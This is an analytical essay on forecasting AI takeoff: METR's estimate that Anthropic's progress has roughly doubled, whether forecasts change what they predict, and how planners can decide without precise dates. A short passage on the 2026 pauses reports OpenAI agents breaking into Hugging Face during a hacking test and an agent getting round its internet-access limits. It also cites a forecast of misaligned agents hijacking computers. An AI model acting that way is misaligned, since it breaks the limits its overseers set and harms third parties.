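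Forecasters can disagree about all of these and still agree that AI is speeding up research today. For a long time they had little evidence even on that point. METR (May 2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. It objected to Anthropic's heavy reliance on a small staff survey and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

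### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic then let METR look for that. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to the investigation between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

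The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models.

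The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for this lower estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its improvement since, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

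METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR adds that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. These numbers are a rough statement of how unsure METR's staff felt, though some accounts have wrongly presented them as a confidence interval or as the limits of what is possible. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the staff disagreed among themselves.

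In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic built its first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one. Extending the 1.9 line into 2027 treats the jump as part of the continuing trend, though it may have happened only once.

### How much of it is due to AI

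METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025.

One reason for giving AI so much of the credit for the speed-up is that METR was confident it could rule out one of the main alternatives, faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a single breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. This argument is convincing for one-time events, but it does not rule out an input that has kept growing faster all year.

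Tadepalli thinks the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments, as distinct from training its final models, was such an input. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

A rough calculation shows why the extra chips matter. Suppose that half of the old pace came from growth in training compute, which did not accelerate. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast. If chips for experiments stayed on their old path, Greenblatt's formula implies that AI made research labour 6.5 times as productive, which is a large gain to expect from an assistant. If labour and chips for experiments rose by the same factor, each needed to rise only 2.8 times, and labour alone would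 explain about 42% of the speed-up.

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw much of Anthropic's data. METR may have had good reasons for its 80% figure that it could not publish. The two figures may also measure different things. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, someone could reasonably attribute the whole increase to AI. But for a forecast it matters how much of the increase came from AI doing research and how much from the extra chips, because a company can copy an AI researcher in seconds but can't build a data centre that quickly.

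Direct evidence of how much AI helps researchers is surprisingly poor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that "four times as productive" should mean the company would be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and technical staff who each get four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

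Staff give much higher figures. The 12-fold speed-up in October's informal polls was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. In a separate survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but 1.4 to 2 for value. People who do a task three times as fast often spend some of the time they save on things they would otherwise have skipped.

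Code output is easier to count than productivity, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that the increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive. For example, if coding had an exponent of one-third in a formula like Greenblatt's, eight times as much code would double research output. His estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

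An experiment would be better than any of these, but experiments have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it lost many developers who did not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also reports that METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also changed who took part.

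### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Estimating r would require almost exactly these numbers.

Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the evidence could help other companies speed up. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought publishing a roadmap for going faster would make the risks worse. That is a respectable reason, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

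Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR had limited access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

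A reader who can't see the evidence should treat the figure of 80% as the opinion of well-placed experts. METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This doesn't suggest that METR invented its result, and hype is an unlikely explanation, because in August Anthropic had publicly claimed less acceleration than METR later found. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

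### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Cotra describes two conditions for the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The first is that the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the speedup is plausibly caused by AI automating research rather than by faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

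In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. In September, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but still found no sustained doubling due to AI. By early November, it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

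Cotra thinks it already has. METR was more cautious about the earlier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but called it plausible that they had crossed the line.

METR's measurements can't settle this because an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with either answer, even without considering how much of the acceleration is due to AI. The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months, and it acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy instead refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above METR's baseline, progress in the past year was only 1.6 times that fast.

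A threshold such as a speed-up of 2 is useful for deciding when to take precautions, and a company can sensibly take them when it is close to the threshold. It is less useful as a sign that takeoff has begun, because the feedback loop does not change in any particular way at that point.

### Why twice as fast can lead to different forecasts

Much depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. If Anthropic's pace doubles every time it makes two years' worth of progress at the old rate, then, since the last two years' worth took one year, the next would take six months, the one after that three months, and the whole infinite series would fit into a single year. Extrapolations of this kind can easily produce superintelligence within a year, as Cotra's naive one does. If the pace instead stays at twice the old rate, the same year brings only two more years' worth of progress at the old rate.

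The feedback model allows the second outcome even if AI is responsible for all of the acceleration. Suppose people and chips provide an effort E that grows at a steady rate, and AI multiplies it, so that R = E × A. If r is below 1, growth in software efficiency eventually settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth of E. Without AI's help, it would have been r times the growth of E. AI therefore speeds up software progress by a factor of

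1/(1 − r)

When r is 0.5, this factor is 2. A company could hand over its research to AI, see software progress double in speed, and stay at that speed for as long as it kept adding people and chips at the old rate. METR's result is therefore good evidence of a feedback loop, if METR is right about the cause, but weak evidence that r is above 1.

Forecasters have interpreted the result very differently. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier and now thinks AI that can take over research will probably arrive in 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on research automation and got a similar answer, with Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

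Mowshowitz thinks there is somewhat less than an even chance that AI able to take over research will arrive in 2027. He notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. That miss is better evidence of how little outsiders knew about Anthropic's research than it is about r, because Greenblatt forecast the speed-up, not how it would change.

Naam is the most sceptical. He thinks much of the acceleration in the public record came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and he has argued that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce a runaway. His first point fits METR's estimate, which was lower, at 1.4, when it included every developer. It fits the newest internal models less well, because no competitor is obviously ahead of them. His second point applies to the loop as it works today, with AI mostly assisting people.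 Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". If AI learns to do so, the loop could become much stronger quite suddenly, and its strength today would be a poor guide to its strength then.

### What would tell these views apart

The next six months of AECI scores should help show whether progress is accelerating. By dprkay's account, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which puts the old one at about 15. If the recent pace holds, Anthropic's best model should gain about 15 points between October 2026 and April 2027. If the pace doubles again, as in the compounding example, it should gain about 30. If the past year was mostly a one-time jump or catching up, the gain could be as little as eight. These differences are large enough to detect, provided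 that Anthropic's benchmarks, which are becoming saturated, can still measure gains.

A steady 15 points would be strong evidence against the fastest forecasts, but it would not show that r is below 1, because AI might be about to do a part of the job that people still have to do. To judge whether it is, it would help to know how often AI makes an important contribution to training without a person directing it, and whether those contributions depend on someone else having chosen the problem.

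Other companies also have capable AI, so if AI is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, their internal models should show a similar one, after allowing for how heavily they use AI. If only Anthropic has sped up, something particular to Anthropic becomes a better explanation. Public scores aren't enough to tell which is the case, because Anthropic's own acceleration was less clear before METR added Anthropic's unreleased models.

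To test Tadepalli's explanation, outsiders would need to know how much computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. A chip shortage would also test it. If the supply of chips for experiments stopped growing and software kept improving just as fast, most of the improvement would be due to AI labour, whereas an immediate slowdown would mean it had been due mostly to chips.

An AI company could learn more by giving a new internal model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and making the others wait six weeks. Nobody would have to work without AI, the requirement that made developers drop out of METR's study. The experiment would measure the gain from one model to the next, which is much closer to what r depends on than the total gain from having AI. It would slow the company somewhat, and teams would share ideas between the two groups, which would make the gain look smaller than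 it is.

McCandlish said that, in the weeks after METR's report, Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its threshold. Another estimate of that speed would do little to help forecast when a takeoff will happen. Separate figures, reported over several months, for growth in experimental computing power and for the gain from each successive model would narrow the range for r far more.

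## Forecasts that change what they predict

Anthropic withheld the figures that would do most to narrow the range for r, partly because competitors could use them to go faster. Publishing evidence that improves forecasts of AI progress may therefore also change that progress. Published forecasts can change it too, because investors, officials and AI companies act on them. Social scientists use the term "reflexivity" for a forecast's effect on what it predicts.

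### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay of that name. He imagined a sound bank during the Depression. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, its customers rush to withdraw their money, and it fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. The prediction is false at first but comes true because the customers believe it.

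Merton had described the opposite case in 1936. Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated while workers became poorer. Socialists spread this prediction, which helped persuade workers to organise, and their unions then slowed the trend.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a published forecast of human behaviour can be correct even if people always react to it. Some economists had concluded that this was impossible. Let p be the announced chance of an event and f(p) its real chance once people have reacted. The announcement is correct if f(p) = p.

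Their main condition is that f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the real chance jump. The real chance can't be lower than the announcement when the forecaster announces 0%, or higher than it when the forecaster announces 100%. So as the announcement rises from 0% to 100%, it must equal the real chance at some point.

Suppose that people take more precautions against an AI accident when they think it more likely, and that the real chance is 0.6 − 0.4p. A forecaster who announces 60% frightens people into cutting the chance to 36%, and looks alarmist. One who announces 36% gets a real chance of 46%, and looks complacent. The correct announcement solves

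p = 0.6 − 0.4p,

which gives p = 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. If the forecaster announces 43%, the real chance is 43%.

To find this number, the forecaster had to know how people would respond. Suppose instead that the real chance is 0.6 + sp, and the forecaster knows only that s lies between −0.6 (warnings make people careful) and 0.3 (warnings make people race). The correct announcement is then 0.6/(1 − s), which could be anywhere from 38% to 86%. Grunberg and Modigliani's result guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't show where in that range the forecast lies.

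If the response to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government bans a risky kind of training once forecasters put the chance of an accident at 50% or more, and the ban cuts that chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. Safety policies with fixed thresholds, such as Anthropic's, could produce jumps like this.

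There can also be several correct forecasts. Suppose that announcing a probability p that Merton's bank will fail makes the actual probability 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would then each be correct if announced. An analyst who announced certain failure would be right every time, even if they knew nothing about banking.

### Learning the response by trial and error

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will respond to a forecast can sometimes learn it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues studied machine-learning models that change the data they are later trained on. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the results, and the new model changes the results again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining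 settles on a model that fits the data it helps produce, as long as people's responses are weak enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape.

The accident example shows why the strength of the response matters. If the forecaster always announces the chance that resulted from the previous announcement, the forecasts run 60%, 36%, 46%, 42%, 43% and stay at 43%. Suppose instead that people react three times as strongly, so that the real chance is 1 − 1.2p, or zero if that is negative. Starting from 50%, the forecasts run 40%, 52%, 38%, 55% and eventually alternate between 0% and 100% forever, even though an announcement of 45% would have been correct.

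Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the forecast with the smallest error need not be the one that best describes the world it creates. In the bank example, announcing a 50% chance of failure is correct but has a Brier score of 0.25, while announcing certain failure causes the failure and scores a perfect 0. Rewarding forecasters only for accuracy therefore gives them a reason to make the world more predictable, even if that makes it worse.

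Banks can learn this way because they make thousands of loans, but takeoff forecasters have no earlier cases from which to learn how people respond to a forecast that takeoff is imminent.

### Whether forecasts speed AI up

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that became a target. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. By 1996, he thought his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). Companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep up with the curve, and the US Semiconductor Industry Association built its roadmaps around it. A shared schedule is valuable in this industry because many firms must be ready at once. For example, a company that develops a better lens for printing circuits two years before anyone makes suitable materials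 cannot sell it until those materials exist.

Using a forecast as a target doesn't guarantee that engineers can meet it. Moore changed his forecast in 1975, to a doubling every two years. Processor speeds had also climbed for decades, but they levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated.

Sarma and colleagues think optimistic AI forecasts similarly attract money and talent. This is plausible, but they cite no evidence. Marcus calls *AI 2027* practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks they want people to believe AGI is imminent so that the companies can raise enormous sums, but he doesn't name any investor whom the scenario persuaded.

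The accusation is hard to test, because better AI models lead to both more investment and earlier forecasts. A useful test would show how investors responded when a forecast moved and little else changed. The closest case came in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates several years later. Investors did not abandon AI, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. But the test was short, because the forecasters had begun moving their dates earlier again by April 2026.

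Investors may not want the fastest possible progress. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced a delay to its next model. Many things affect a share price on any one morning, but if investors simply rewarded promises of speed, the price should have fallen.

Forecasts by AI company leaders probably have more effect, because they also control the budgets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. If he hires staff and buys chips to meet that date, his forecast is partly a plan. This may be one reason company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic in Todd's review.

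Targets can also make a forecast come true without the progress people cared about. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick, substantially different from the public one, in LM Arena, a popular ranking. If companies train for a benchmark because people are watching it, someone may forecast the score correctly and still be wrong about what the models can do.

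A forecast can also have the opposite effect to the one intended. *AI 2027* described events its writers hoped would not happen, but Vice President Vance seemed to refer to it in May 2025 while talking about an AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Someone who reads about a dangerous race may decide either to slow down or to try to win it.

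### Forecasts, incidents and the pauses of 2026

AI companies held back some of their work in 2026, but most of OpenAI's decisions to do so were responses to things that had already happened, and none of those described here needed a forecast that could defeat itself. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it paused more in September after an agent got round limits on its internet access. It also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what Zvi, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures, meaning roughly that the model didn't reliably behave as its developers intended.

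Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known call for a slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons, that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also forecast that within six to 12 months, powerful AI agents with the wrong goals might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attack made this forecast easier to believe. On its own, the attack would mainly have been a reason for OpenAI to fix its tests, and a much weaker reason for the whole industry to slow down.

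Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest response to a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first main stage of building the model, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he said no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. He thought AI might soon be able to build its own successors without people, and he wanted better security and alignment first. He also argued that people's choices change the chance of disaster, so building AI isn't like rolling dice. Alberto acknowledges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read Amodei's first essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale. Outsiders also can't tell what the company would have done without the forecast.

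The effect on AI progress has probably been small. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, and Google kept releasing models too. ETV Bharat points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still doing the assessment that found that Anthropic was speeding up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-week delay leaves the best horizon about 23% shorter than it would have been. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect that difference.

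Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days at most, and by less if older models could do much of the work in the meantime. Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which could add 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September.

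People responded to Amodei's first essay in opposite ways. Alberto reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported it. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A forecaster would have struggled to predict beforehand even whether the essay would speed AI up or slow it down.

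### Why AI Futures attaches a condition to its dates

Forecasters can avoid predicting such responses by forecasting what would happen if nobody slowed down. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that all their dates would now assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. They admitted they had been unclear about this before. Their published notes implied that they had allowed for government intervention, but they had hardly thought about it, and some of them had assumed there would be none. Their earlier dates may therefore rest on different assumptions, depending on which forecaster gave them.

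They thought a conditional date would be more informative than one that tried to allow for every possible slowdown. For a government deciding whether to intervene, they are right. It needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, and it can't learn that from a forecast that already includes its intervention. They have also changed their model so it can estimate the effect of policies that restrict computing power, which would let the government compare its options.

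The condition removes only one side of the problem, because forecasts that attract investment could still bring the dates forward. The model relies on an assumption about how fast computing power will grow, and that growth depends partly on what investors expect.

The forecasters also want the condition their forecasts depend on to fail. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international deal. Someone who wants a pause has a motive to publish early dates, but there is little sign that this has distorted the forecasts. In December 2025 the group moved its dates later, even though this weakened the case for a pause. In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and said they had mostly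 avoided looking at the results while choosing the model's inputs.

### What the condition costs

In August, Kokotajlo gave November 2027 as his median date for an Automated Coder. Suppose companies delay several models and no Automated Coder exists by then. Without the delays, his forecast might have been right, or the technology might still have taken longer than he expected. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the outcome would neither confirm nor refute his forecast.

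If an Automated Coder arrives by then despite the delays, people will know that it was feasible. The condition therefore mostly protects the forecasters from being shown to have predicted AI too early, which is their critics' usual charge.

The wording of the condition also matters. Anthropic's six-week delay arguably breaks the August condition already. In November, in a passage that Zvi quotes, the forecasters assumed only "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but "substantial" could mean six weeks or a year. "Deliberate" is also ambiguous. If OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra out of caution, the slowdown was deliberate. If OpenAI held it back because a model that ignores its instructions isn't good enough to use, the cause was a technical obstacle, which a good forecast should have allowed for. Halstead, one of the August forecasters, thinks alignment problems could plausibly be what delays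 an Automated Coder, so this distinction could decide how people score the forecast.

People who have to plan for what will actually happen need an unconditional forecast. Suppose the chance of a milestone by some date is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

If the chance of a slowdown is 60%, the overall chance is 26%. Anyone who reads the headline 50% as the overall chance will be too confident in both cases.

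Scoring conditional forecasts only when their condition held can be unfair to the forecaster. Imagine 100 forecasts, each giving AI a 50% chance of reaching some milestone within a year if nobody slows it down. Progress is fast enough to reach the milestone in 50 cases, but alarmed governments intervene in 30 of those. They don't intervene in any others, so the condition holds in 70 cases, and AI reaches the milestone in 20 of them, or 29%. The forecaster was right about how often progress would be fast enough, but looks badly overconfident because governments intervened only where AI was about to reach the milestone.

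Forecasters could reduce these problems by defining in advance what counts as a slowdown. For example, they could count only delays that companies announce with dates, and move the forecast by no more than the length of the delay. They could also publish an unconditional date next to the conditional one.

A public measure of how fast AI is improving would help show whether companies had slowed down. OpenAI has published data over time on its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text. Zvi says in *AI #197* that the company suggested using it to help pace frontier development. Outsiders would have to be able to check such figures, but Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators now working inside AI companies are not getting the full access the companies promised. And if regulators used perplexity to decide who had to slow down, companies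 would have a reason to make their models look worse than they are.

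## Why planners say a precise date is not needed

Officials preparing for AI may not need to know whether it will arrive in 2028 or 2038, or whether companies will slow down first. Some planners instead choose actions that work reasonably well across the whole range of dates that well-informed people find credible, much as a family can sensibly buy fire insurance without knowing when its house might burn down.

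On this view, forecasters still help guide decisions. They need to estimate how early and how late AI could plausibly arrive, and very roughly how likely each part of that range is.

### Ord's case for a broad range

Toby Ord defends this approach in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

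Ord mainly argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. In early 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that AI resembling a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Someone who is sure of either date must think the other side is very unlikely to see things more clearly, but Ord says that when equally capable people disagree, the other person is right about half the time.

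Many of these people are also unsure of the date. Epoch AI summarised the leading estimates in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. A co-author of *AI 2027* gives a similarly broad forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Someone who gives several experts equal weight should be less certain than they are on average, because the variance of the combined forecast is

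average variance of the experts' forecasts + variance of their mean dates

If three experts' forecasts for the arrival of AI have means of 2030, 2038 and 2046, and each forecast has a standard deviation of five years, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about eight years.

This is a good argument against siding with whoever sounds most confident. It doesn't establish exactly how wide the range should be, because that depends on whose views the planner counts. A planner could reasonably give less weight to experts who have kept underestimating AI, although accuracy in forecasting benchmark results has so far been a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust.

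Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against AI arriving early by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for AI that comes soon. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival, leaving too little effort for work that takes longer to produce results.

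After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, Ord mistakenly thought there was no time to write another. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. A new book would therefore keep about 80% of the expected value it would have had without the risk of AI arriving first. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or an organisation. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity, and it took 17 years to grow to more than 10,000 members.

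Ord accepts that work on AI safety may do more good now, while few people are doing it, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account.

### When a better forecast changes nothing

Suppose preparing for AI costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20 if AI arrives before a government would otherwise be ready, the same ratio as in the earlier example of training inspectors. Preparing is then worth the cost on average if the chance of AI arriving that early is above 5%.

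If its advisers put p between 10% and 60%, the government should prepare, because preparing costs 1 and the expected saving ranges from 2 at 10% to 12 at 60%. Researchers might spend years narrowing the range to between 30% and 35%, but the decision would be the same.

This is an expected-value calculation, which weights each outcome by its probability. A government whose advisers can't agree on any probabilities can use minimax regret instead. *Lecture 04* (2025), a set of notes on decision-making, defines an action's regret as the difference between its result and the best result available in the circumstances. Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

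| Action | Regret if AI arrives early | Regret if AI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Don't prepare | 19 | 0 | 19 |

Both methods favour preparing, but they assume that the preparations will work. If the preparations have only a 30% chance of working, they avoid an average loss of 6 instead of 20, and preparing is worthwhile only if p is above 17%. That threshold is within the advisers' range, so a more precise forecast could change the decision. A planner who wants to ignore the date needs to know quite a lot about how well the preparations work.

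### When a better forecast is worth paying for

Timing matters more to someone choosing between projects of different lengths. Suppose a funder can pay for a two-year project worth 10 or a ten-year project worth 25, and neither is worth anything if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. To keep the example simple, assume that AI won't arrive within two years. The ten-year project is then the better choice if the chance of AI arriving within ten years is below 60%, because

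25 × (1 − 0.6) = 10

Ord's median estimate is 12 years after he wrote, so he presumably puts the chance of arrival within ten years a little below half. If that chance is 45%, the ten-year project is worth 13.75 on average, and the funder should choose it.

A perfect forecast would let the funder choose the two-year project whenever AI was going to arrive within ten years. The average result would be 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 25 = 18.25, so the forecast would be worth up to 4.5. Real forecasters are less reliable. The table shows the value of learning whether a forecaster expects AI within ten years, assuming equal reliability about early and late arrival.

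| How often the forecaster is right | Average result | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 15.70 | 1.95 |
| 100% | 18.25 | 4.50 |

The first forecaster is right more often than not but doesn't help the funder. If this forecaster predicts early arrival, the funder should raise the chance of it from 45% to 55%. That is still below the 60% threshold, so the funder should fund the ten-year project anyway. In this example, a forecast is useful only if the forecaster is right at least about 65% of the time.

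A forecast is also worth more when the decision is a close call. Perfect knowledge would be worth 6 to a funder who began at 60%, exactly on the decision threshold, but less than 1 to a funder who began at 5% or 95%.

The ten-year project is also the better choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 10, compared with 15 for the two-year project. If the funder can divide the money, putting 60% into the ten-year project reduces the largest regret to 6. This split is an attractive hedge for a funder who has no idea when AI will arrive, but the rule gives the same split for one who is 95% sure that AI will arrive within ten years. That funder would get 4.75 on average by splitting the money and 10 by choosing the two-year project.

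Oddly, adding an option can also change the choice between the others under this rule. Suppose the money can't be divided and someone proposes a crash programme worth 20 if AI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. The largest regrets become 15 for the two-year project, 20 for the ten-year project and 25 for the crash programme. Under the rule, the funder should now switch from the ten-year project to the two-year one, even though the new programme ranks last.

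### Testing plans against many futures

In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), Lempert, Popper and colleagues describe a method for making decisions under deep uncertainty, when the people involved don't know or can't agree on the right model or on how likely future events are. They say planners can start from accurate, uncontroversial predictions. Otherwise, people may argue about the predictions instead of the policy, or choose a plan that fails if the predictions are wrong.

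Their method, called robust decision making, starts from a plan. Analysts use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, then look for what the failures have in common. Decision makers revise the plan, and the analysts test it again.

RAND used this method to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases. In about 120 of them, it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate, which RAND counted as a failure. The plan failed mainly when three conditions occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, a smaller share of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Any one of these conditions alone did little harm.

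The agency could not find out whether all three would happen. But if it kept the same early investments, checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acted when the gap grew too large, the plan would fail in only about 30 cases. The agency chose a version that also added recycling and stored more surplus water, which reduced the failures to 25. Most of the improvement came from being ready to adjust the plan, and none of it required a better climate forecast.

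The cases are not equally likely futures, so 25 failures out of 200 do not mean a 12.5% chance of failure. The method also needs a model that includes the events that could ruin the plan. Hydrologists understand how rain refills an aquifer much better than anyone understands how AI would speed up its own development. If every run contains the same mistake about AI, a plan could succeed in thousands of runs and still fail in practice.

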